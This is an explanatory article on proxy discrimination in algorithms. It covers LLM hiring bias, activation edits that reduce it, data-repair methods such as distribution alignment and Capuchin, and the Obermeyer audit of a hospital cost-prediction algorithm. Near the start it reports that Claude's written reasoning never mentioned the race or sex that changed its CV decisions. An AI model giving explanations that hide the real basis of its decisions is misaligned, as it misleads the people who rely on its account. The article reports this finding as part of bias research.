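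Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation slightly increased the average gap, but the effect varied by model and wasn't statistically significant.

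Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the model itself. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept often corresponds to a particular direction among those numbers. They ran the models on invented scenarios that signalled applicants' race, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference between the averages as a direction for race. They did the same for sex. While the model read real CVs, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

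edited activation = activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If text about White applicants averages 3 along this direction and text about Black applicants averages 1, every activation moves to 2 along it. The part of each activation at right angles to the direction stays the same.

The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It also lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. According to Karvonen and Marks, earlier work by Nguyen and Tan had only halved the bias and had not carried over well to new prompts.

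In a further experiment that comes close to testing proxy use, Karvonen and Marks removed applicants' names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are mostly White institutions in the same cities. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. A college also signals prestige and location, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race. But the edit shrank this gap too, even though its direction for race came from scenarios unrelated to colleges. This is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college and used it, but it isn't conclusive, because the direction may also capture other differences between the groups in the scenarios, such as assumptions about class.

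The edit requires access to a model's internals, which an employer using a commercial service usually doesn't have. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with White applicants and men with women, so age, disability and other ethnic groups would each need their own directions and tests.

Race and sex may also affect decisions through other judgements, such as how expert a person seems. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies an internal direction for expertise and shows that shifting a model's activations along it changes hiring decisions. It also reports that behavioural tests often understate the distinctions that models represent internally. A model can represent a distinction without using it in a decision, but a different prompt may be enough to change that.

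## Removing or adjusting proxies, and what it costs

An organisation that finds a proxy it can't justify has to decide how much of the variable to remove. Deleting the column is simple, but it also discards any useful information about the target, which finer methods are designed to keep. Most of these methods require data on who belongs to which group, some only during training and others every time the model scores somebody. Using group data for every score is much harder to defend legally.

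### Dropping the variable

In the first version of the two-postcode bank example, postcode was the only input. Without it, every applicant scores 0.80 and the bank approves all 1,000. The approval gap disappears, but 200 of the 1,000 borrowers fail to repay, compared with 50 of 500 before.

The loss is usually smaller in real models because they have other inputs that can make up for the one removed. Sharma trained a model on census data to predict which Californians earned more than $50,000, and removing education lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. A small loss may mean that other columns carry the same information, in which case they may also reveal the group.

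Designers are somewhat inconsistent about which variables they drop. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, reviewed eight prediction tools from US criminal justice. All eight left out race, and three also left out some variables that correlate with it. The designers of a federal parole tool, for example, dropped employment and education because they were "heavily correlated with race". Yet all eight tools kept the current charge or criminal history. In Yang and Dobbie's data from New York City, Black defendants had missed an average of 1.9 earlier court dates, compared with 0.9 for white defendants.

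A stricter rule would drop every input that correlates with race. Yang and Dobbie tested 11 typical inputs, found that all of them correlated with race, and concluded that the rule is unworkable. But they had 264,379 cases, enough to make even a trivial correlation statistically significant. Together the inputs explained only 8.5% of the variation in race, and a correlation cut-off of 0.3 would have kept all 11. Their result is a good argument against dropping every correlated input, but not against dropping only the strongest proxies.

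### Coarsening or capping it

Coarsening merges revealing values into a broader one. In the Adult data, "husband" and "wife" almost always reveal a person's sex. If an analyst merges them into "spouse", the new category is 89% male in a dataset that is about two-thirds male, so it still indicates sex, but less reliably.

Capping does the same at one end of a numeric variable. Sharma suggests trimming length of credit history so that it stops revealing age but still helps to predict repayment. Here is an invented example with 1,000 applicants:

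| Length of credit history | Aged 62 or over | Under 62 | Share aged 62 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| 10 to 20 years | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| 20 to 30 years | 50 | 130 | 28% |
| Over 30 years | 100 | 20 | 83% |

If the lender records everything above 20 years as "20 or more", the last two rows merge and the highest share falls from 83% to 50%. The lender can still tell a new borrower from an experienced one, but it now treats 21 years of payments the same as 40.

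Capping can't help when the revealing values are in the middle of the range. It also doesn't change values at the uncapped end. In this example, a history of under 10 years is still a fairly good sign that someone is under 62.

### Subtracting what the group explains

Another option is to keep the variable but remove the part that group membership predicts. With two groups, the linear version of this is

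adjusted value = value − (own group's average − overall average)

Suppose group A earns $50,000 on average, group B earns $40,000, and the groups are the same size. The lender subtracts $5,000 from everyone in group A and adds $5,000 to everyone in group B. Both groups now average $45,000, so the correlation between adjusted income and group is zero. But the lender has to know each applicant's group, and two people from different groups who both earn $45,000 now have adjusted incomes of $40,000 and $50,000.

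Even a score that has zero correlation with group membership can reveal it. Suppose everyone in group A scores 50 on a test, while members of group B score 0 or 100 equally often. Both groups average 50, so the subtraction changes nothing. Yet the score still identifies everyone's group, because only members of group A score 50.

A decision tree could separate groups A and B with two questions. A linear model can also produce unequal outcomes once someone applies a threshold to its score. If the lender approves people who score above 60, it approves nobody from group A and half of group B, even though the groups' average scores are identical.

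### Aligning whole distributions

The natural next step is to make the entire distribution match, not just the average. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, do this for one numeric variable at a time:

1. Find the person's rank within their own group.
2. Look up the value at that rank in every group.
3. Replace the person's value with the median of those values, which is the midpoint if there are two groups.

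The paper illustrates this repair with made-up scores on the SAT, a US college admission test. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, and no one can infer a person's sex from the repaired score alone.

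An organisation can also go only part of the way:

repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully aligned value

With λ at one half, the woman's score becomes 687.5 and the man's 562.5.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy separately for people with each outcome and averaged the two, so that guessing scores 50%. Aligning men's and women's data in the Adult dataset lowered this figure from about 74% to 72%. In the German credit data, aligning borrowers on either side of age 25 lowered it from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. Feldman and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the data, because other repair methods produced the same decline.

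The Adult figure also omits the predictive performance lost by deleting unordered columns, such as occupation and relationship. The team deleted them before it started measuring because the method needs values it can put in order. However, repairing Adult for sex and race together reduced performance about as much as repairing it for whichever of the two caused the larger loss alone.

Ties cause a practical problem. In the test where everyone in group A scores 50, full alignment gives half of each group 25 and the other half 75. Because group A's members are all tied, the software has to choose at random which of them get 75. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), which proposes a different randomised repair, warns that such methods may be impractical for loans because people could get a different answer by applying again.

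Features can also act as a proxy in combination, even after each one has been aligned separately. Suppose applicants take two tests, and the scores on each test have the same distribution in both groups. In group A, people who do well on one test also do well on the other, while in group B they do badly on the other. Aligning each test separately changes nothing because the distributions already match, but the two scores together still indicate the group.

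Later methods relax some of these limits. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), a survey, describes a framework that can adjust any number of variables, numerical or categorical. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) describes a repair that is designed on a small research dataset and then applied to a larger archive. The repair also aligns the groups only among people who share some other characteristic. If that characteristic were occupation, the repair would leave differences between occupations alone.

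### Learning a representation that hides the group

A learned representation replaces the whole record with a new list of numbers. In a common design, one network produces the list, a second tries to predict the target from it, and a third tries to predict the group. Training adjusts the first network so that the second succeeds and the third fails:

loss = error in predicting the target − λ × error in predicting the group

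Because the third network takes the entire list as input, this method can remove combined proxies that column-by-column repair would miss. But it removes only what that network can detect, and a stronger network trained later may still recover the group. The new numbers also have no plain meaning, so a lender that must explain a refusal can't cite a reason such as a missed payment.

Feldman and colleagues compared their alignment with an early representation method by Zemel and colleagues on the Adult and German data. At any given level of fairness, some version of their alignment was more accurate than the earlier method. The alignment may not account for all of that advantage, because even without it, their logistic regression was much fairer and more accurate than the one in Zemel and colleagues' tests. Feldman and colleagues think this may be because they weighted the two outcomes equally.

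### Repairing the database

None of these methods asks whether a difference between groups is legitimate. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, leave that decision to people. Experts mark some variables as admissible, which means that the protected characteristic may influence the outcome through them. Everything else is inadmissible. Software then adds and deletes rows in the training data until this condition holds:

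Among people with the same admissible values, the target is unrelated to the protected characteristic and the inadmissible variables.

The experts don't have to draw a full causal diagram. Salimi and colleagues prove that a model trained on the repaired data is fair in this sense if it reproduces the probabilities in that data well.

In an invented example, 100 people have the same occupation, education, age and working hours. These attributes are all admissible, but marital status is not.

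| | High income | Low income | Share with high income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married, before repair | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Unmarried, before repair | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Married, after repair | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Unmarried, after repair | 20 | 30 | 40% |

The software deleted ten married high earners and added ten unmarried ones. These 20 changes are the fewest that can repair this table. Finding the smallest repair in a large database is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but the team's programs took 12 to 40 seconds on the 48,000 records in Adult.

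The smallest repair lowers the share of married people in this table from 60% to 50%, so the training data no longer match the people the model will score. A simpler method keeps the share at 60%. It multiplies the row and column totals and divides by the table's total, which gives 24 and 36 for married people and 16 and 24 for unmarried people. This takes 24 changes instead of 20, but its fairness guarantee carries over better to new data.

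In the Adult experiment, Salimi and colleagues treated marital status as inadmissible and most other columns as admissible. They measured bias by comparing the odds of a high-income prediction for men and women with the same admissible values. A partial repair removed almost half of the bias and lowered accuracy by only one percent. The repairs reduced bias about as much as deleting sex and marital status did, but left accuracy much higher. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), a later summary of this work, attributes the higher accuracy to enforcing the fairness condition only approximately.

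The result of the repair depends heavily on what the experts mark as admissible. In a second experiment, on records of reoffending in Florida, the team treated previous convictions as admissible. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, treating convictions as admissible leaves that bias in the repaired data. The edited table also contains records of people who never existed, which an organisation may find awkward to explain to a regulator.

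*OTClean* (Milani and Salimi, 2024) aims for the same kind of condition while limiting how much the data change. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible. This requires a lot of computation on large datasets.

### The feature adjuster

Sharma's paper of November 2026 offers a repair to go with its test for revealing values. A second model, the adjuster, calculates a correction for each person from the inputs that passed the test, and the organisation adds the correction to the proxy. Training minimises

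loss = (highest group share in any region)² + λ × average squared correction

A smaller λ allows larger corrections. Since a region's share jumps whenever someone crosses its boundary, training uses a smoothed version that counts each person partly in neighbouring regions. The adjuster needs group data only during training, so the organisation can score applicants without knowing their race.

On synthetic data, adjustment reduced the highest group share by 35% to 72%, and every variable that had failed the proxy test then passed it. For proxies that were also highly predictive, including the original variable instead of removing it raised AUC by only 0.042 to 0.051, and the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of that gain.

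The census experiment tested education as a proxy for belonging to "some other race", a category that covers about 12% of the sample. These are the results for an adjuster built from a neural network:

| Version of education | Highest group share | AUC gained over removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 0.010 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24% | 0.009 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16% | 0.008 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14% | 0.005 |
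| Random noise added | 15% | 0.000 |

Adding noise to a variable is an easy way to hide what it reveals, so it is a useful comparison for the adjuster. Noise hid group membership about as well as the adjuster did, but it made the variable useless. However, education only just counted as a proxy, even at the lenient threshold of 28%, so the lightest of these adjustments would have been enough.

A more serious problem is that the correction is a fixed calculation from inputs the final model also receives. A flexible enough model can repeat that calculation and undo the correction to recover the original variable. So the inputs, taken together, contain the same amount of information about the group as before the adjustment. This may partly explain why accuracy held up so well.

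Sharma acknowledges that the method addresses only single proxies and that nobody has established whether it would satisfy discrimination law. It could help a lender show that no single input reveals an applicant's group, but it doesn't prevent the model from using information about the group.

### Using the protected characteristic in training

Yang and Dobbie propose including race while fitting the model, so that other variables don't absorb its effect, and then neutralising it when making predictions. The method comes from earlier work by Pope and Sydnor. The Federal Reserve's credit study used much the same calculation to test for proxies, whereas Yang and Dobbie want courts to use it to make decisions.

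Their example has 50 Black and 50 white defendants. A criminal record is more common among the Black defendants (80%) than the white ones (30%), and the model predicts who will miss a court date. It works in two steps:

1. Fit the model with both criminal record and race. A record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk, and being Black adds 33.0.
2. Give everyone the same value for race when predicting, namely the average. Half of the defendants are Black, so everyone gets 16.5 points.

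If the analyst leaves race out of the first step, a record appears to add 70.7 points. The extra 16.7 is the effect of race, which the model has attached to the criminal record because the two are correlated. The three approaches give these predictions:

| Model | Risk without a record | Risk with a record | Average racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race used throughout | White 4%, Black 37% | White 58%, Black 91% | 60 points |
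| Race left out | 11% | 82% | 35 points |
| Race used in fitting, then averaged | 20% | 74% | 27 points |

The third model always gives two people with the same record the same score. Subtraction and alignment don't guarantee this. The remaining 27 points come from the difference between groups in how many people have records. Yang and Dobbie don't count this part as unwarranted, but they acknowledge that biased policing could have produced some of the records, and their method can't correct for that.

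Another suggestion is to fit the model on white defendants alone and apply it to everyone. The idea is that a white person's record is less likely to reflect biased policing, so the model learns how a record actually relates to risk. But a Black defendant whose record is longer because of biased policing would still get a higher score.

The two-step calculation works most cleanly in a simple regression. More flexible models often spread an effect across several correlated inputs, so including race in training doesn't guarantee that the model will assign all of race's effect to the race variable.

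### The dispute over accuracy and legality

Yang and Dobbie simulated these models on the New York data. If the city released half of all defendants, Black defendants would make up 69.5% of those released under a model that leaves race out, and 70.4% under the two-step model. They estimate that the two-step model would release 1,700 more Black defendants over five years. Because the total stays the same, it would also release 1,700 fewer white defendants. At a release rate of 90%, which is closer to the city's actual rate of about 85%, the difference is only 0.05 percentage points, or roughly 170 people.

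The loss of accuracy was small. With half of defendants released, 8.38% missed a court date under the model without race and 8.40% under the two-step model. Yang and Dobbie put the difference at 8 extra missed appearances, although their published rates imply about 40. Either number is far below 1,700. But none of these models predicted well. Even the one that used race throughout explained only 4.5% of the variation in who appeared, so there was little accuracy to lose. The loss could be larger where race or its proxies predict the outcome strongly.

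Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Yang and Dobbie discuss, propose a method that gives up no predictive accuracy. They would let the model use race fully, including any differences between groups in what each variable means, and then set a separate threshold for each group to reach the racial balance society wants. Yang and Dobbie accept the statistical argument but doubt that the method is legal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate would have qualified for promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the exam would have made it liable for disparate impact.

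They think their own method is easier to defend legally. Under the US constitution's equality guarantee, courts examine racial classifications very strictly, but this method never gives two people different scores because of their race. They argue that even if a court applied the strict test, correcting for proxy effects would be a good enough reason for the method to pass.

Prince and Schwarcz are less comfortable with the first step. In a passage quoted by Yang and Dobbie, they write that the method openly discriminates between protected groups, even though it aims to protect people from discrimination. Whether the method is discriminatory depends on whether discrimination lies in how a model is built or in how it treats individuals. The second view seems more convincing for a model that gives identical people identical scores, but a court could easily take the first. According to Yang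 and Dobbie, no commonly used criminal justice tool uses race as an input.

Outside mortgages, most lenders would have to fit the model using estimates of applicants' race, and because of errors in those estimates, the model would still capture part of the effect of race through the other variables.

### Testing again after removal

Whatever method an organisation chooses, it has to retrain the model and repeat its tests, because the remaining variables may act as proxies in place of the one it removed. The retest should use records that were not used to design the repair.

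For methods that change the data, the most direct check is to predict the group from the repaired inputs. Feldman and colleagues connect this to the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as a sign of disparate impact. They use the average error, which is the mean of the error rates for the two groups, so that guessing gives 50%. If the protected group's approval rate is β, the data can't support a breach of the rule as long as every possible model for predicting the group has an average error above

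½ − β/8

When β is 40%, the limit is 45%. To see why, suppose a lender breaches the rule by approving 40% of the protected group and more than 50% of everyone else. An analyst could guess that refused applicants belong to the protected group and approved ones don't. This guess is wrong for 40% of the protected group and fewer than 50% of the others, so the average of the two error rates is below 45%.

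The guarantee applies to the best possible predictor, but an analyst can only try particular ones. On partly repaired versions of Adult, a simple method called naive Bayes predicted people's sex no better than guessing, yet further repair made the income predictions more equal. The analyst therefore needs a flexible model, as with the joint test on the original data. The test is also weak when approvals are rare. If a lender approves 4% of the protected group, the limit is 49.5%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

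The feature adjuster shows that good results from testing variables one at a time aren't enough. Ceccon and colleagues found that strong proxies let a model confine label errors to one group, which is another reason to check the inputs jointly.

After using the two-step method, an analyst should compare the model's weights with those from a version that includes race. Testing again whether the inputs predict the group wouldn't show whether the method worked, because it leaves the inputs unchanged. In New York, a drink-driving charge lowered the predicted risk of missing court by 7.2 points when race was left out and by 6.4 points when it was included, so the model without race was still using the charge partly as a proxy for race.

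## The health-cost algorithm: how the fault was found and what it did

Most of the methods so far work on a model's inputs. They would have done little to fix the best-known case of a target proxy, a US algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developer had already left race out of the inputs, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

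### The care programme and its two thresholds

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complicated health problems. Patients in these programmes get a dedicated team of nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems have to choose which patients to enrol.

Ideally the algorithm would pick the patients who would benefit most, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Future need is also hard to measure, so the developer trained this algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending over the following year. The audit tested whether cost is a good substitute for need, but not whether the neediest patients benefit most.

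The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims. They included age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race.

The hospital in the study used the score in two ways:

- **At the 97th percentile and above**, the system automatically identified the patient for enrolment.
- **From the 55th percentile**, it referred the patient to their primary care doctor, who saw information from the patient's records and decided whether the programme would help.

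### What the auditors could see

Companies rarely let outsiders examine a commercial algorithm, so researchers usually have to guess how it works from its results. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores and the target, along with each patient's later health and costs, all from one large academic hospital.

The researchers studied primary care patients covered by risk-based contracts from 2013 to 2015. Under these contracts, a hospital typically loses money if its patients cost more than expected. The data included 100,009 yearly records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all of them insured. The hospital's records contained self-reported race, so the team avoided the errors that come from inferring race from other data. They counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, and excluded from the White group anyone who also named another race or ethnicity.

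| Yearly average | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |
| Medical costs | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

An auditor who looked only at the scores would have found no sign of bias against Black patients. Their average score was slightly higher than that of White patients, and they made up 17.7% of the patients above the automatic threshold, the 97th percentile, but only 11.9% of the sample. A Black patient was therefore about 1.6 times as likely as a White patient to be above the threshold, so the algorithm would have passed a selection-rate test such as the four-fifths rule.

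Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more.

### Testing the scores against health, then against cost

The main test, calibration across groups, checked whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same average outcome. The result depends on which outcome the auditor chooses. Obermeyer and colleagues started with health because the algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, whereas a developer would normally use the model's own target.

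The researchers first measured health by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had 26% more. Black patients were also sicker than White patients at lower scores.

A count of diagnoses misses undiagnosed illness, so the team also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, a difference that earlier clinical research suggests is associated with a 7.6% higher death rate. Their HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher, which the research suggests is associated with a 30% higher death rate. The team didn't count deaths at the hospital, so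 these death rates are extrapolations.

The programme might have improved the health of the people it enrolled, which would make later health a poor test of the score. The team ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

They then repeated the calibration test with cost as the outcome:

| Score | Black patients' costs | White patients' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Top 5% | $35,541 | $34,059 |

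The differences are about 3% and 4%, so by the developer's own standard the model worked well.

Both results can be true because Black patients generated lower costs than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, by an average of $1,801 a year. Some conditions are more expensive than others, so the team also compared patients with the same specific illnesses, and the gap was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

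Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to get to a clinic, take time off work or arrange child care. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may have less trust in the health system. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor were significantly more likely to take up recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. The audit didn't measure how much each possible cause contributed.

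### Why accurate cost predictions were biased on health

A simple model shows why the two results had to go together. Suppose each chronic condition adds *b* dollars to anyone's yearly costs, but Black patients receive *d* dollars less care than White patients who are equally ill:

White patient's cost = *b* × conditions

Black patient's cost = *b* × conditions − *d*

If the score is calibrated for cost, Black and White patients with the same score have the same average cost. Setting the two averages equal gives

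Black patients' average conditions − White patients' average conditions = *d* / *b*

If *b* were $3,000 and *d* were $1,500 (both invented values), Black patients would have half a condition more than White patients at every score. A White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with three and a half would both cost $9,000.

In this model, any score that passes the cost test fails the health test unless *d* is zero. Better software or more patients' records would not help, because the score already predicts cost correctly for both groups.

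This is also why a search for input proxies would have missed the fault. Uncomplicated diabetes, for example, appeared in 22% of Black patients' yearly records and 8% of White patients'. That was one of the largest differences between the groups, but the correlation between diabetes and race is only about 0.15, half the common cut-off of 0.3. The Bayes factor is 2.75, too low for diabetes to count as a proxy even under a lenient version of the distributional proxy test. A reviewer would have kept the variable anyway, since the staff of a programme for sick people need to know who has diabetes. Removing it would probably have made matters worse for Black patients by hiding an illness that they have more often.

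The inputs played some part. If the model had used only the number of conditions each patient had, equally sick people would have received equal scores, and the model would have overestimated Black patients' costs. Detailed records of past care and spending allowed it to match each group's costs so closely. Testing all the inputs together might have shown that they reveal race, but finding that cost was the problem requires comparing the scores with another measure of need.

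### Where 17.7% and 46.5% come from

The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that keeps the number of places the same:

1. Find a White patient above the 97th percentile and a sicker Black patient below it.
2. Give the White patient's place to the Black patient.
3. Repeat until the next White patient to lose a place is as sick as the next Black patient to gain one.

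In a small invented example, a programme gives eight of its ten places to White patients, who have 9, 8, 7, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2 conditions, and the other two to Black patients. The Black patients below the threshold have 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The first swap replaces a White patient who has 2 conditions with a Black patient who has 7. The second replaces one who has 2 with one who has 6, and the third replaces one who has 3 with one who has 5. The next two patients both have 4, so the swaps stop. Black patients now hold five of the ten places, up from two.

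The top 3% of the hospital's yearly records over the three years is about 3,000 records, so raising Black patients' share of that group from 17.7% to 46.5% would shift roughly 860 places to them.

The simulation measures how far apart the groups were, but it doesn't forecast what a better algorithm would do. It only swaps White patients above the threshold for Black patients below it, so a very sick White patient who missed the threshold never gets a place. It also ranks people by the conditions they turned out to have, information no algorithm would have in advance.

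### Three models with the same inputs and different targets

For a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues built three new models that excluded race and differed only in what they predicted. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted health, measured by the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The team trained the models on a random two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

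The table shows the share of each outcome that the top 3% of patients accounted for under each model. For example, the 3% of patients with the highest predicted total cost went on to generate 16.5% of all costs.

| Target | Total costs captured | Avoidable costs captured | Chronic conditions captured | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
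| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, with the same people, inputs and training method. This is the best evidence in the study that the target caused the problem.

The change would capture noticeably less of the hospital's total spending, but only half a percentage point less of its avoidable spending. Avoidable spending is the more relevant measure for care management programmes, which mainly work by preventing the crises that put people in hospital and which increase some other costs, such as primary care and help at home. The avoidable-cost model captured more of this spending than the total-cost model and selected more Black patients. Black patients had lower spending on planned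 care, such as specialist visits, but used emergency care more, which probably explains why a model that left out planned care selected more of them.

Predicting total cost was an ordinary choice. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and public agencies and non-profit hospitals used similar tools. Obermeyer and colleagues call the developer's choice reasonable because one aim of the programme was to save money.

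None of the three models came close to 46.5%. A hospital that changed its algorithm's target should therefore expect an improvement closer to the one in this table than to the one in the simulation.

### How little the doctors corrected

Enrollment depended on more than the algorithm's score. Although 3% of the yearly records were above the automatic threshold, only 1.3% belonged to people who enrolled. Doctors could have noticed that some of their Black patients were sicker than the scores suggested.

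To see whether they did, the team compared actual enrolment with several simulated rules:

| How the places are filled | Black patients among those enrolled | Share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random within each score band | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions within each score band | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
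| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The random rule enrols people from each band at the same rate as the hospital did but ignores everything else about them. The share of Black patients in actual enrolment was only 0.9 percentage points higher than under this rule. Enrolling the people in each band whom the new health model predicted to be sickest would have made it 8.6 points higher than under the random rule. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. That may overstate the correction, since their statistical test found no clear difference between actual enrolment and random choice (p = 0.83).

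In the last column, the people who enrolled accounted for no larger a share of the population's chronic conditions than a random selection of people with the same scores would have. But this isn't a clean test of doctors' judgement, because enrolment also depended on which clinic a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had continuous insurance.

### The maker's replication and the new target

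The team contacted the manufacturer only after finishing the analysis, and no team member took money from it. The manufacturer then repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance, and confirmed the result. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This total covers the whole dataset, so it isn't comparable with the difference of one condition per person at the 97th percentile.

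The two sides then kept the same patients, inputs and training process but changed the target from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

Some improvement was to be expected, because the new target included health, which the test measured. A follow-up with laboratory results would have been more convincing. Still, it is impressive that the index removed so much of the gap without using race as an input or any of the repairs described in the previous section.

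The article describes an unpaid collaboration to develop the idea further and include it in a future version of the product. It is unclear whether hospitals ever received such a version.

The manufacturer's work is also the main evidence that the problem extended beyond the original hospital. To repeat the audit at another hospital, an independent team would need that hospital's scores and patient records, and no such repeat appears to have been published.

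### How many people the finding covers

News reports often mention 200 million people, an industry estimate of how many people in the United States have their risk scored each year by tools of this kind. The estimate covers many products. In an interview for PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, one of the researchers gave a lower figure, over 100 million, for a category of algorithms from several manufacturers.

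The number of people this algorithm scored is less certain. The full title of an earlier conference version, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), gives 70 million, but the final article gives only "millions". The audit examined 49,618 people.

Other tools that predict cost probably have a similar fault, because it comes from a gap in spending between Black and White patients rather than from anything specific to this product. The size of the fault could easily differ, though, because the gap would be smaller at a hospital where the two groups receive more equal care and might be larger at one with many uninsured patients.

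The study has other limits. Its main analysis compared only Black and White patients, its data end in 2015, and chronic conditions are only one way to measure need. All of its figures for fairer selection come from simulations, so nobody knows how the patients who missed out would have fared in the programme. Privacy rules prevented the team from publishing the records, so they released their code and a synthetic dataset, which let others rerun the calculations but not check them against real patients.

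### Optum's reply and the New York letter

The article didn't name the product. Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. Optum said it appreciated the researchers' work, including their confirmation that the model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Healthcare Finance News. But it called their conclusions and the hospital's use of the model "misleading". Optum said the cost model was only one of many things a health system should consider, the most important being the doctor's expertise, according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database.

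Optum had a point about the hospital's role, since the hospital set the thresholds and decided how to use the scores. The rest of its reply is weaker, because nobody had disputed that the model predicted cost well, and the enrolment figures suggest that doctors' expertise did very little to correct the scores. Obermeyer also rejected the idea that one company was to blame, and said the problem was how the whole health system approached these decisions.

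New York's regulators reacted almost immediately. On 25 October 2019, Linda Lacewell, head of the state's Department of Financial Services, and Howard Zucker, the health commissioner, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes them as saying that such results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". The letter was the first step in an investigation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, but it is unclear how it ended.

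The study also got attention in Washington. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to two federal agencies and five large health companies, asking what they were doing about biased algorithms (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*). In 2020 Congress requested a federal review of health algorithms that use race or ethnicity. That request covered a different problem, since this algorithm didn't use race. But when the responsible agency invited comments, some of the 42 respondents pointed out that an algorithm can be biased without including race (Jain, Brooks and colleagues, 2023, *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*).

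### The federal rule on decision tools in December 2026

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The US rule that fits this case most closely is a section on "patient care decision support tools" that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added to its Section 1557 regulations in May 2024. The term covers tools that help assess a patient's health or determine eligibility, but not tools for tasks such as scheduling, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. An algorithm that selects patients for a care programme would probably qualify.

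The section forbids hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify any tool with inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. HHS explained in a letter that the rule does not prescribe how to look for that risk.

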